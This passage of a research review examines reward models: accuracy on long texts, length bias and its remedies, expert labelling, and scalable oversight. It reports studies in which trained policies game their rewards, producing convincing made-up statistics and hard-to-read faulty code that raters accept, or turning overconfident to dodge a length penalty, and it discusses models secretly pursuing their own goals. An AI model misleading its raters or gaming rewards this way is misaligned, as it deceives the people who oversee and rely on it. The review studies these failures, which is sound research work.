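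Omissions are even harder to detect. In a mystery, the detail that identifies the murderer may look trivial when it first appears, so a good summary of that passage leaves it out, and no later step can recover it. Wu and colleagues give the related example of love or resentment that builds up through many small signs, each too minor for a chapter summary. More labels or more careful labellers would not fix this, because labellers who correctly choose the best summary of a passage can still choose one that omits something needed to summarize the whole book.

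The labellers' reports fit this explanation, although they also describe simpler mistakes. The models most often confused characters and credited them with the wrong actions. They also handled flashbacks badly, and one summary of Barack Obama's *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. Summaries of non-fiction, which usually depends less on late revelations, did better. All six non-fiction books among the 40 ranked in the top 11 for average rating.

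Wu and colleagues considered letting labellers look things up in the original text, using the lower-level summaries as a guide, but left the idea for later because of their models' short context and the extra work for labellers. Looking things up would probably have caught the marriage proposal. It would help less with the mystery, since a labeller has to suspect that something is missing before looking for it. Dividing the task into steps does make it easier to find the source of an error, since anyone can trace a doubtful statement back through the summaries to the passage it came from.

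The alternative is to give the reward model the whole text and rely on what it learned from short ones. It could then, in principle, connect a clue in chapter 3 with the solution in chapter 30. But it would score long texts without having been trained on any human judgments of them, and its mistakes could be of any kind. With splitting, people can properly judge every item they label, and the likely mistakes are known in advance. Either way, developers need some people to read whole texts to learn how good the results are. In 2021, the models' context was too short for them to score whole books directly. Current models can read a book at once, so how well they judge long texts now matters in practice.

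### Accuracy on long inputs

In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) built Long-RewardBench, a benchmark in which a judge reads up to 128,000 tokens of source material and picks the better of two answers about it, or ranks several. Most of the judges they tested were generative reward models, language models that write a verdict instead of producing a score. The table shows the percentage of pairs each model judged correctly at each length, next to its result on RewardBench, a benchmark of short texts.

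| Judge | RewardBench | 4K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B | 84.4 | 65.4 | 27.4 | 16.8 | 19.0 | 0.8 |
| The same, after long-text training | 84.3 | 65.4 | 54.8 | 48.2 | 52.6 | 73.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 85.4 | 74.9 | 44.5 | 32.8 | 45.7 | 36.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 84.1 | 61.4 | 59.6 | 64.2 | 69.8 | 80.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 57.9 | 57.5 | 56.5 | 64.7 | 80.9 |

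Guessing would score 50%, and models fall far below that partly because they stop following the required format on long inputs and give no usable verdict. Con-J was also built for at most 32,000 tokens. Users would easily notice these failures, unlike a confident wrong score.

Nobody could have predicted any of this from the RewardBench column, where all five entries are within 4 points of one another. But Tang and colleagues' benchmark doesn't isolate length. Qwen2.5-72B and Gemini did best on the longest inputs, which suggests that those items were easier in other ways. The labels are also doubtful for some tasks, because Tang and colleagues ranked answers with automatic measures. For summaries they used a version of ROUGE, which counts overlap with a reference text. Stiennon and colleagues had found that ROUGE agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from a policy trained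 without human feedback, and about 50% of the time on summaries from one trained with it.

The long-text training in the second row borrows from both earlier approaches. Tang and colleagues picked out the parts of a long document that mattered for a question and had a strong model judge the answers from those parts alone. They then used its judgments as labels to train the reward model on the full document. The method has the same weakness as splitting a book, because a detail that seemed irrelevant during selection cannot influence the label.

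Reward models that output a score gained only about 2 points from this training, which Tang and colleagues attribute partly to the models' already high accuracy. The collapse on long inputs may therefore mostly affect models that write verdicts. The researchers also used the retrained Con-J to choose the better of two answers to each of 4,000 long prompts, then fine-tuned a policy on the chosen answers. The policy improved on a separate long-text benchmark. Choosing answers with a reward model for short texts did not give a useful training signal.

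Newer models do better but have not closed the gap. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) used 243 pairs from the same benchmark to test decision models, which choose an answer without writing out their reasoning. DReX-Max and Span-02 scored 69.8% and 68.7%, level with Claude Haiku and Opus but 11.5 to 14 points below GPT-5.6. Mercury-Decide was right on 72.7% of the 216 shorter pairs but failed on the 27 longer ones. The paper suggests passing only the relevant parts of a long text to smaller judges, which is another form of splitting.

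Models did worse on longer inputs in two other benchmarks. In *MemoryRewardBench* (2026), once inputs exceeded 32,000 tokens, many judges began changing their verdicts when the two candidates swapped places. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested answering ordinary questions about long texts rather than scoring answers. The decision model Jev was 93.5% accurate on texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens but 74.5% accurate at around 20,000, and it did worst when the evidence was near the middle.

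### Accuracy on long outputs

A long answer to a short question poses a different problem, because the reward model has to judge a long text. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 reward models on answers that averaged about 3,000 tokens. Most items required choosing the best of four answers, and the top model was right 74.9% of the time.

Huang and colleagues conclude that reward models lag significantly on long answers, but their figures give this limited support. The top three models scored 74.9%, 74.6% and 74.4% on the long answers, and 74.9%, 72.3% and 76.5% on RewardBench 2, which has much shorter answers. The labels are also uncertain. Except for maths, GPT-4o scored the answers against criteria written for each prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the result. A version of GPT-4o tested as a judge without those criteria picked the labelled answer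 only 60.9% of the time.

A second experiment controlled length more carefully. The researchers generated answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and inserted false statements or harmful phrases, about one per 1,000 tokens. They paired each answer with an otherwise identical one that had correct or harmless text in the same places. GPT-4o became less accurate as answers got longer, and it missed errors in the middle more often than errors at either end. An 8B reward model that outputs a score stayed fairly accurate on longer answers but was better at catching errors near the end. Since the longest answers contained about eight errors each, a single error in a long answer would probably be harder to find.

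Huang and colleagues also tested transfer from short to long answers. They divided 30,000 comparisons into four groups by answer length, trained reward models on each group, and tested them on the long-answer benchmark. Ordinary reward models, which output a score, did about equally well whichever group they trained on, while models that write verdicts did better after training on longer answers. The result for ordinary reward models is encouraging, but AI judges supplied the training labels and most of the test labels. Neither this study nor that of Tang and colleagues had people read the long texts and choose between the answers, so neither measures how well human judgments of short texts carry over to long ones.

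## Length: when a reward model scores answers by how long they are

Length is probably the best-documented shortcut feature in reward models. The longer answer in a labelled pair is often the better one, because someone who knows more about a question usually has more to say. People also tend to give credit for looking thorough. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that labels in three preference datasets favoured the longer answer 56%, 60% and 63% of the time. Preferring the longer answer is a weak rule, but it works on any subject, and a model can apply it without the knowledge needed to judge whether, for example, an answer about tax law is correct.

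The researchers also tracked the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers in each pair during training. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, so the model learned little from them. The pairs that were easy for the model, where it confidently agreed with the label, were mostly ones in which people had preferred the longer answer. Where it was confidently wrong, it had usually picked a longer answer that people had rejected.

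### How much of the gain came from longer outputs

Singhal and colleagues used the datasets WebGPT (long answers to general questions, with human labels), Stack (technical questions, labelled by upvotes) and RLCD (conversations in which a language model was told to write one answer worse than the other). For each dataset, they trained a reward model from Llama 7B and then a policy with PPO. They grouped the policy's outputs from before and after PPO into 20-token length bands and compared the average reward within each band, so that any gain within a band couldn't come from outputs moving to a longer one.

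| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always picking the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of score and length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Total gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain within bands of equal length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
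| Share of the gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The 2% for WebGPT is less reliable than it looks, because few outputs from before and after PPO had similar lengths. A stronger KL penalty kept the lengths closer together, and the shares were then 15%, 57% and 19%. Stack's share may be higher partly because its outputs were already close to a length limit before PPO began.

Labels that favoured length only 56% of the time could produce a correlation of 0.72 because a high correlation doesn't require a large bonus per token. A reward model that had learned nothing except a tiny preference for length would have a correlation of 1. The WebGPT model beat the length rule by only 6 points, so it had probably learned little besides a preference for length.

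The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that uses nothing but length:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

The reward peaks at a target length L, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT. Policies trained on this reward beat the starting policy 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Policies trained on the learned reward models beat it 58%, 58% and 63% of the time.

The judges here were language models imitating human preferences, and they may favour length too. Such a bias can't fully explain the results, because picking the longest of eight outputs from the starting policy won only 48% of the time on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, although those outputs were longer. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the policy has to lengthen its answers by adding description. If so, some of the improvement was real, and the experiment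 casts more doubt on the reward models, which provided almost no benefit beyond that of a token count.

### A small bonus over a large difference

Suppose a reward model scores content perfectly but adds 0.002 for every token. The table gives the probability it assigns to the longer answer being preferred.

| Extra tokens | Length bonus | Equal quality | Longer answer worse by 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
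| 100 | 0.2 | 55% | 14% |
| 500 | 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 88% | 50% |
| 3,000 | 6 | 99.8% | 98% |

If a reward model adds 1 point per 500 extra tokens and the labelled pairs never differ by more than 500 tokens, the bonus is at most 1 point. Between two equally good answers, that gives the longer one at most a 73% predicted probability of being better, σ(1). The bonus can reverse close calls but not a quality gap of 2 points, so a test on similar pairs would find a mild bias. If the worse answer is 3,000 tokens longer, however, the same reward model gives it a bonus of 6 points. This outweighs its 2-point deficit and puts it 4 points ahead, for a predicted probability of 98%, σ(4). A policy in training chooses the length of its answers, so it can make them long enough for the bonus to outweigh differences in quality.

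In real reward models, the score need not rise linearly with length. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a small network to predict the score from length alone. Scores rose steeply with length among short answers, levelled off among longer ones and sometimes fell slightly among the longest. Assuming a constant bonus per token would then exaggerate the danger. But the fitted curve covers only the lengths in the data, and the GENIES short-to-long test showed that a length preference can carry over to a new range.

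### Changing the training pairs

The most direct remedy is to balance the training data so that length doesn't predict which answer wins. Singhal and colleagues grouped pairs by their difference in length, in steps of 10 tokens, and discarded pairs until the longer answer won as often as it lost in each group. On Stack, this removed the correlation between reward and length, and the resulting policy beat the standard PPO policy 57% of the time with answers averaging 148 tokens instead of 257. On WebGPT, it also removed the correlation, but the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation was still 0.62 after balancing, and the policy lost to the standard one.

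Balancing lowered accuracy by 7 to 9 points on the three datasets. Part of that drop occurred because the test labels also favour longer answers, so a preference for length had inflated the model's accuracy. A gentler method added pairs in which one answer was written for the prompt and the other for a different prompt, which a model can't rank without using their content. This roughly halved the correlation between length and reward on WebGPT without lowering accuracy on any dataset, but the policies' answers still grew longer.

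Developers can also write new pairs instead of discarding old ones. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee generate pairs designed to separate content quality from wordiness. However, someone has to check that the rewriting changed only what it was meant to change.

A third option is to keep every pair and change how much each one counts. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) used RM-Bench, a benchmark with three versions of each answer: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The paper's 9-billion-parameter reward model scored 87.6% on the easy split, where the correct answer has the more elaborate style; 70.6% on the normal split, where the styles match; and 42.4% on the hard split, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

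The researchers estimated how giving each training pair more weight would change the model's loss on the easy and hard splits. They then solved for weights that should make the model worse on the easy split and better on the hard one, and retrained it with those weights. Accuracy rose by 14.2 points to 56.6% on the hard split and fell by 14.0 points to 73.6% on the easy split, so the overall score hardly changed. Because the researchers used RM-Bench to choose the weights, its results are biased in the method's favor. On RewardBench 2, a fairer check, accuracy fell by 1.4 points. The same weights also reduced length bias in models with 2 and 27 billion parameters, which suggests that the weights reflect something about the data.

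### A separate score for length

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, let the reward model learn about length but kept that knowledge in a part they could remove. Their model has two output layers, or heads, one for quality (Q) and one for length (L). During training the sum of the two scores goes into the usual Bradley–Terry loss, with two additions:

length loss = |ρ(Q, length)| − ρ(L, length)

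orthogonality loss = |W_Q · W_L|

Here ρ is the correlation across a training batch, and W_Q and W_L are the weights of the two heads. The first term pushes the quality score's correlation with length toward 0 and the length score's toward 1. The second term makes the heads use different directions in the model's internal state. Setting the quality weights to zero could satisfy both terms, so the researchers fix the size of the weights. Only the quality head scores outputs during policy training.

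On a test set of human preferences, ODIN's quality score had almost no correlation with answer length, and its accuracy was 69.2%, compared with 70.1% for an ordinary reward model. Eight students rated answers from policies matched for answer length and preferred the answers from policies trained with ODIN. Subtracting a fixed penalty per token also helped, but less.

The accuracies split by length are less reassuring. ODIN agreed with people 82.4% of the time when they had chosen the longer answer and 45.4% when they had chosen the shorter one. The ordinary model scored 86.8% and 39.3%. People chose the longer answer in 66% of pairs, so these figures imply that ODIN picked it in about 73% and the ordinary model in about 78%. ODIN probably still favours longer answers more than people do because its loss measures correlation over a whole batch of different prompts, which can be zero even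 if the model favours the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

### Correcting scores afterwards

Regression offers a way to correct for length without retraining. AlpacaEval is a test in which a language model compares a system's answers with a baseline's on 805 instructions. When Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked GPT-4 to be concise or detailed, its win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. They modelled the judge's choices as

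P(system m beats baseline b) = σ(θ_m − θ_b + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x).

The θ terms are the general quality of the two systems, Δ is the difference in length, s is its standard deviation, and the last term accounts for how each system handles the difficulty γ_x of instruction x. Because of the tanh function, each further increase in the length difference adds less. A difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76, and a difference of six counts as almost exactly 1. After fitting the model, the researchers set the length term to zero and averaged the predictions to estimate what the win rate would have been if both answers had been equally long.

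GPT-4's range shrank to 41.9–51.6%. The correlation with rankings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though with 38 systems the improvement could be chance (p = 0.07). The adjustment takes almost no computing, but a developer can exploit it by cutting bad answers down to a few characters, so that the regression attributes their losses to length. This raised one system's score from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting the size of φ reduced that score to 12.2%.

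Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, applied a similar idea to reward models. They used a regression on answers of similar length to predict each answer's score, then subtracted that prediction from the actual score. This raised the average RewardBench score of 33 reward models by 3.11 points, and correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor.

However, *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness as in ODIN. The correction cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when all prompts were pooled. But among answers to the same prompt, which are the ones best-of-n compares, all four of the newer reward models tested favoured shorter answers after the correction, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before.

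Two newer methods change the reward model's internals. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, average the internal states for wordy correct answers and for concise correct answers to the same questions, and take the difference as a direction p. They then remove that direction from every internal state h before the model computes its score:

new h = h − (p · h) p

In best-of-64 selection, this reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt from 0.10 to 0.04. Average accuracy on GSM8K rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

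*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) prepares several such corrections, for features such as length and confidence, and applies them to the output layer. For each new dataset, the method selects the features that most affect the scores, without using labels. Across five reward models, average accuracy on RM-Bench's hard split rose from 52.5% to 60.8%. The developer still has to list the possible biases in advance.

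### When the fix moves the problem elsewhere

The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty for each token from the reward while the policy trains. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, training with a penalty failed to raise the reward at all on two of the three datasets. Lamparth and colleagues' penalty shortened a 3-billion-parameter model's answers from 204 tokens to 170, but accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41% while the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. The same training without the penalty changed neither accuracy nor confidence.

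The policy may have found another way to score well. Hedges such as "I'm not entirely sure" use up tokens, and reward models tend to score hedged answers lower, so dropping hedges saves tokens and tends to raise the score. This explains the policy's confidence better than it explains the lost accuracy, which may also come from leaving out useful intermediate steps.

A benchmark of fixed answers can't detect this kind of failure. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a fix that works, one that shifts the policy toward another bias, and one that removes useful signal can all give identical results on such a benchmark, even if the benchmark includes the true reward. They recommend using the corrected reward model for best-of-n or a short training run with at least two different policies, then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in the outputs. None of the 30 published remedies they surveyed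 came with enough evidence to rule out a shift to another bias.

### Tasks that need long answers

Some answers have to be long, so removing every effect of length also removes information about quality. Suppose complete repair instructions average 800 tokens and incomplete ones 300. A score that tracked completeness perfectly would correlate strongly with length, and ODIN's loss would penalise that correlation. Huang and colleagues' method assumes that true quality is, on average, unrelated to length, which is false here.

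Shorter answers can also be more likely to be correct. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes a test on 16,384 attempted solutions in which accuracy fell from 92% among the shortest tenth to 14% among those that reached the length limit. The reward model's average score fell by a similar amount, from 0.88 to 0.13, so most of its preference for short solutions was justified. Training with no correction for length shortened the policy's answers by 35%, while training with the strongest correction lengthened them by 34%. A partial correction left their length almost unchanged.

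Fein and colleagues answer the objection by aiming for length to make no difference when correctness is the same, rather than for zero correlation between length and score. The model can then still reward a long answer for what it contains. On RewardBench 2, the scores of Skywork-Llama-8B, a leading reward model, had a correlation of 0.27 with length, yet in a controlled test the same model gave correct answers lower scores for being wordy. Forcing the correlation to zero would have made that bias worse. Their correction raised the correlation slightly, to 0.31.

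But this approach requires answers that differ in length and are known to be equally good. Those are easy to make for school maths and much harder for an essay or a legal opinion. So the correction, like the reward model itself, is easiest to learn from easy cases but also has to work on hard ones. A direction learned from GSM8K did carry over to RewardBench 2, but for the open-ended AlpacaEval prompts the researchers built new directions from prompts of the same kind.

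### Do current reward models still have the bias?

Reward models still have a length bias, but it is usually weaker than in 2023 and no longer always favours long answers. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on school maths problems, each with a wrong answer of about 184 words, a concise correct answer of 171 and a wordy correct answer of 477. All five treated the two correct answers differently. An older model based on DeBERTa, a small language model, did no better than chance at preferring the concise correct answer to the wrong one, but it usually preferred the wordy correct answer. Several newer models, trained on data selected to counter length bias, preferred the wrong answer more often when the correct one was wordy than when it was concise.

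The average correlation of 0.10 in their best-of-64 test is also far below the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues measured, although the prompts and policies differed. Reward models do worse when style and human preference conflict. Liu and colleagues collected such pairs from Chatbot Arena, and five reward models agreed with the human choice in only 20% to 51% of them. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, from the same family as Skywork-Llama-8B, agreed in 23%. Votes that go against the usual pattern are probably more likely to be mistakes, so these figures may overstate the bias.

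Long outputs can have causes other than a biased reward model. The review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) points to a flaw in GRPO that lengthens outputs, especially incorrect ones, even when the reward comes from an automatic check of the answer.

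## Expert work: judgments that few people, or none, can check

Lay raters often can't check specialist work, but they can still see how long an answer is, how confident it sounds and how many sources it cites. Their labels are then likely to reward these features.

### What specialists notice

*SciArena* (2025) shows how specialists' votes differ from the public's. It collected 20,832 votes from 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications, who compared language models' answers to questions about the scientific literature. The analysis adds style features to the Bradley–Terry model, where a positive coefficient means voters favoured the feature. The table compares the results with those from Search Arena, where the general public votes on answers based on web searches.

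| Feature of the answer | Researchers (SciArena) | Public (Search Arena) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.141 | 0.33 |
| Number of citations | 0.039 | 0.209 |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.155 | 0.29 |
| Citations that don't support it | −0.154 | 0.27 |

The public gave answers almost as much credit for irrelevant citations as for good ones, whereas the researchers marked answers down for irrelevant citations. A reward model trained on the public's votes could therefore learn to reward citations whether or not they are relevant. Expertise may not explain the whole difference, because the questions differed and SciArena put its answers into a standard format before showing them.

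A second expert from a closely related field judged the same pairs and agreed with the first 82% of the time. OpenAI's o3, the best of the language models tested as judges, agreed with the experts on only 65.1% of pairs, although such judges exceed 70% on general benchmarks. By the formula used earlier for summaries, 82% agreement implies that each expert picks the better answer about 90% of the time. A perfect judge would then match an expert's vote about 90% of the time, and o3 would be right on about 69% of pairs. This rough estimate suggests that disagreement among experts explains only a small part of o3's low score.

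### Scientists' ratings of research ideas

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest comparison of reward models with specialists. The researchers gave language models the central puzzle from a recent paper, asked for hypotheses, and had the paper's author rate some of them. The 25,139 usable sets of ratings cover novelty, feasibility and the probability of being true. The researchers used each scientist's ratings to form pairs of hypotheses, then measured how often different judges preferred the same one as the scientist.

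| Judge | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability of being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a leading general reward model | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, which searches the web | 43% | 41% | 55% |
| Reward model trained on biologists' ratings | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Reward model trained on social scientists' ratings | 64% | 62% | 67% |

The general reward model did little better than chance, so its training on ordinary preference data was almost no help here. Training on scientists' own ratings helped a lot, so a model of this size can learn at least part of their judgment. But even within one field, training on ratings of one quality did not teach the models to judge another. Reward models trained only on novelty ratings were right about feasibility 41% to 49% of the time.

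Bao and colleagues point out that their reward models' accuracy exceeds the 61% rate at which independent reviewers of conference papers agree with each other. The two figures are hard to compare because the reviewers were different people judging whole papers, whereas each pair in the reward models' test came from a single scientist judging ideas about their own work. The scientists' ratings also have biases that a reward model could learn. Scientists rated hypotheses as more probable when the hypotheses resembled their own, and they knew that an AI had written the ones they were rating.

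### What an expert label measures

Benchmarks in medicine and law show why it matters who supplied the labels and how. For *Med-RewardBench* (2025), three general practitioners with four to five years of clinical experience chose the better of two answers on six criteria, including accuracy and relevance. All three agreed completely on most of the criteria. At least two agreed on every item, but this is less informative because two of three people choosing between two answers must always agree.

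*LegalRewardBench* (2026) has 1,331 pairs of answers to legal questions. In a double-blind check of 5% of them, people agreed with one another, and with the automatic labels, about 80% of the time. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) checked an AI judge's labels against those of three other AI judges. The judges agreed 84.3% of the time on whether the sources supported an answer. But 86% of the answers were labeled "fully supported", and judges who gave that label at random at that rate would agree on at least 74% of answers. Agreement between AI judges also can't rule out shared mistakes that a lawyer would catch.

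Specialists' labels also depend on what they are asked to judge. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected more than 40,000 comparisons in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They required annotators to have a relevant degree for science and technology questions and work experience in software engineering for code, and they asked the programmers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on the programmers' labels scored 94.0% on the easy split of RM-Bench, where style favours the correct answer, and 52.2% on the hard split, where style favours the wrong one. The model trained only on general labels scored 90.4% and 67.5%.

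The programmers may have judged well by the standards of their work, where readable code is valuable. But someone who paid for their expert labels to train a reward model to find correct programs would have got a model with a stronger preference for style. The subject of the labels was also a poor predictor of where they helped. On general knowledge questions in JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones, the model trained on code labels scored 74.0% and the one trained on science and technology labels scored 63.0%.

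More labels from non-experts are unlikely to solve the problem. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) notes that reward models and automatic metrics already outperform non-expert raters in many cases, so only the highest-quality labels can improve them further.

### When a policy learns to convince its raters

The difficulty grows when a policy trains on such judgments. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people judged a policy's outputs before and after the policy's training. In one task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes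 to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

The researchers knew the right answers but trained the policies on imperfect rewards. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

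| Task and reward | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for the task | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Raters approved the trained policies' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often than the original ones, but the trained policies' outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. In the first row, raters judging the trained policy's outputs did worse than a coin toss. They spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs than on the original ones, so carelessness doesn't explain the change. The trained policies produced convincing but made-up statistics and tangled programs that raters struggled to read. Some faulty programs passed every test the raters wrote.

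Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) cast serious doubt on the cause in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found that the reward models never saw the passage and that the policy saw fewer than 500 tokens of it during training. GPT-4o, which they used to check the shortened passages, classified 86% to 88% of them as lacking the information needed to answer. If a policy can't find the right answer and its reward model can't recognise it, the policy can raise its score only by sounding convincing.

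They then reran the experiment with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but withheld the text again, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the lost accuracy. The older model or the lack of step-by-step reasoning probably contributed to the original decline.

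Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human ratings or rerun the other two settings, although they found that the code also cut off about 30% of the programming problems. In *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, Wen's team replies that such cuts are common in practice and that they hid the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source.

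The raters' errors were real, but they are weak evidence that ordinary training misleads people to this extent. They better show what happens when the judge who provides the reward lacks the information to tell right from wrong. Restoring the missing text solved that problem for the passages. A lay rater reading advice on drug doses lacks years of training, which is harder to supply than missing text.

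### Is evaluation easier than generation?

People may be able to judge tasks they can't do themselves. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, argues that evaluation is easier than generation across many domains. A spectator can tell who is winning a match without being able to play, and a customer can choose a good phone without being able to build one. Leike accepts that there are exceptions. For example, it is easier to sign your name than to tell whether a scribble is your signature.

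Leike proposes giving people AI assistants to help with judgments they can't make alone. A programmer may miss a bug in a large program but can confirm it once an assistant points to the faulty line and an input that triggers it. People would first train assistants on tasks they can judge unaided, then judge harder tasks with the assistants' help, and use those judgments to train assistants for even harder tasks.

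Leike expects alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend, to be easier to evaluate than to produce. If good ideas in the field were as hard to evaluate as to produce, researchers could not convince colleagues of an idea until those colleagues had thought of it themselves. Researchers do persuade one another, so evaluation must usually be easier.

This is a good argument that judging research is easier than doing it, but judging may still be too hard. The programming example is also about confirming a flaw that someone has found. Before relying on a program, people need to confirm that no flaws remain, which is much harder. Leike also objects that an AI trained on people's approval has an incentive to produce proposals that look good but contain flaws people would miss. Human researchers want approval too, but nobody has generated thousands of versions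 of their work and kept the ones that reviewers liked. The maths results described earlier also give the general claim only limited support.

### When experts' judgment also fails

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that experts cannot reliably judge some parts of alignment research. They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. Anyone can tell whether a picture contains a bus, though it is hard to write a rule for recognising one. They are concerned with "hard-to-supervise" fuzzy tasks, where human judgment is systematically wrong.

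Their main example is assessing the safety of a new AI model by estimating the probability that it is not secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Developers can't test this by giving the model a chance to do serious harm, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or measurements of the model's internal states. They then have to judge what each result implies about behaviour that nobody has observed.

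They also have to combine the results, which can go wrong even if every study is sound. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of clearing a model that is dangerous. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten clear it is about one in ten million. But suppose all ten rely on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all would clear the model if that assumption were false. Then the chance that all ten clear it is at least 5%. A reviewer who checks the studies one at a time may miss the shared assumption.

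Most experts in a field can share the same mistaken belief. In the 19th century, most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led physicists to abandon the idea. Further research usually corrects such mistakes, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't depend on this, because the correction might come only after a dangerous model is in use.

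More expert labels don't help when the experts share a mistake. Training a policy to win their approval removes only the errors they catch, so the resulting research could pass every review and still be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues assume only that the AI's training rewards work that people approve of, not that the AI is trying to deceive anyone.

### Training on an easier proxy

If nobody can label the real task well, developers can train on a related task that they can label. Bowkis and colleagues call these the true task and the training proxy. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The proxy is easy to score because developers can run the tests and compare the results with the predictions.

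Some transfer is plausible because an AI that predicts the results well may have learned what makes models honest or dishonest, which would also help it design new experiments. But it may have learned only how models behave in that kind of test. If existing tests all miss some form of dishonesty, an AI could predict every result correctly and still design experiments that miss it too, so a perfect score on the proxy would not be enough to tell which it had learned.

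To tell the two apart, developers have to score at least some attempts at the true task. They can do this when scoring is merely expensive. A hospital could train a reward model on 10,000 cheap labels and pay specialists to check only 200 of its judgments. But if even the best experts are systematically wrong about the true task, their checks show only whether the model agrees with them, however many judgments they check. The case for the proxy then depends entirely on an untested assumption about generalization.

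Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions. One is a theory good enough to predict when skill will carry over, but no such theory exists yet. The other is to make the true task easier to judge, for example by dividing it into smaller questions or having two AIs debate it. Either method would still need people to make some difficult judgments and to combine answers whose errors may be related.

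They worry less about differences between training and deployment, because developers can keep training a model on the cases it encounters in deployment. That works for the proxy, which developers can continue to score, but it would not fix a poor match between the proxy and the true task.

### The case for many checkable tasks

Another hope is that training on many proxies will work even if no single one is a good match. Bowkis and colleagues cite a 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for the view that reinforcement learning on an ever wider range of mostly checkable tasks will also make models good at tasks that are hard to check. A possible example is that language models already write well, although no formula defines good writing. Bowkis and colleagues reply that writing is still easy to supervise, so training on human feedback or a model's own criticism can explain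 the skill better than transfer from maths and code.

The strongest recent evidence for the hopeful view comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The researchers had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattering agreement with users. For each kind, the agents tried to improve a model's scores on three to five benchmarks without seeing the test questions. In all ten cases, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents knew nothing about. These gains also held when the researchers applied selected methods to larger models.

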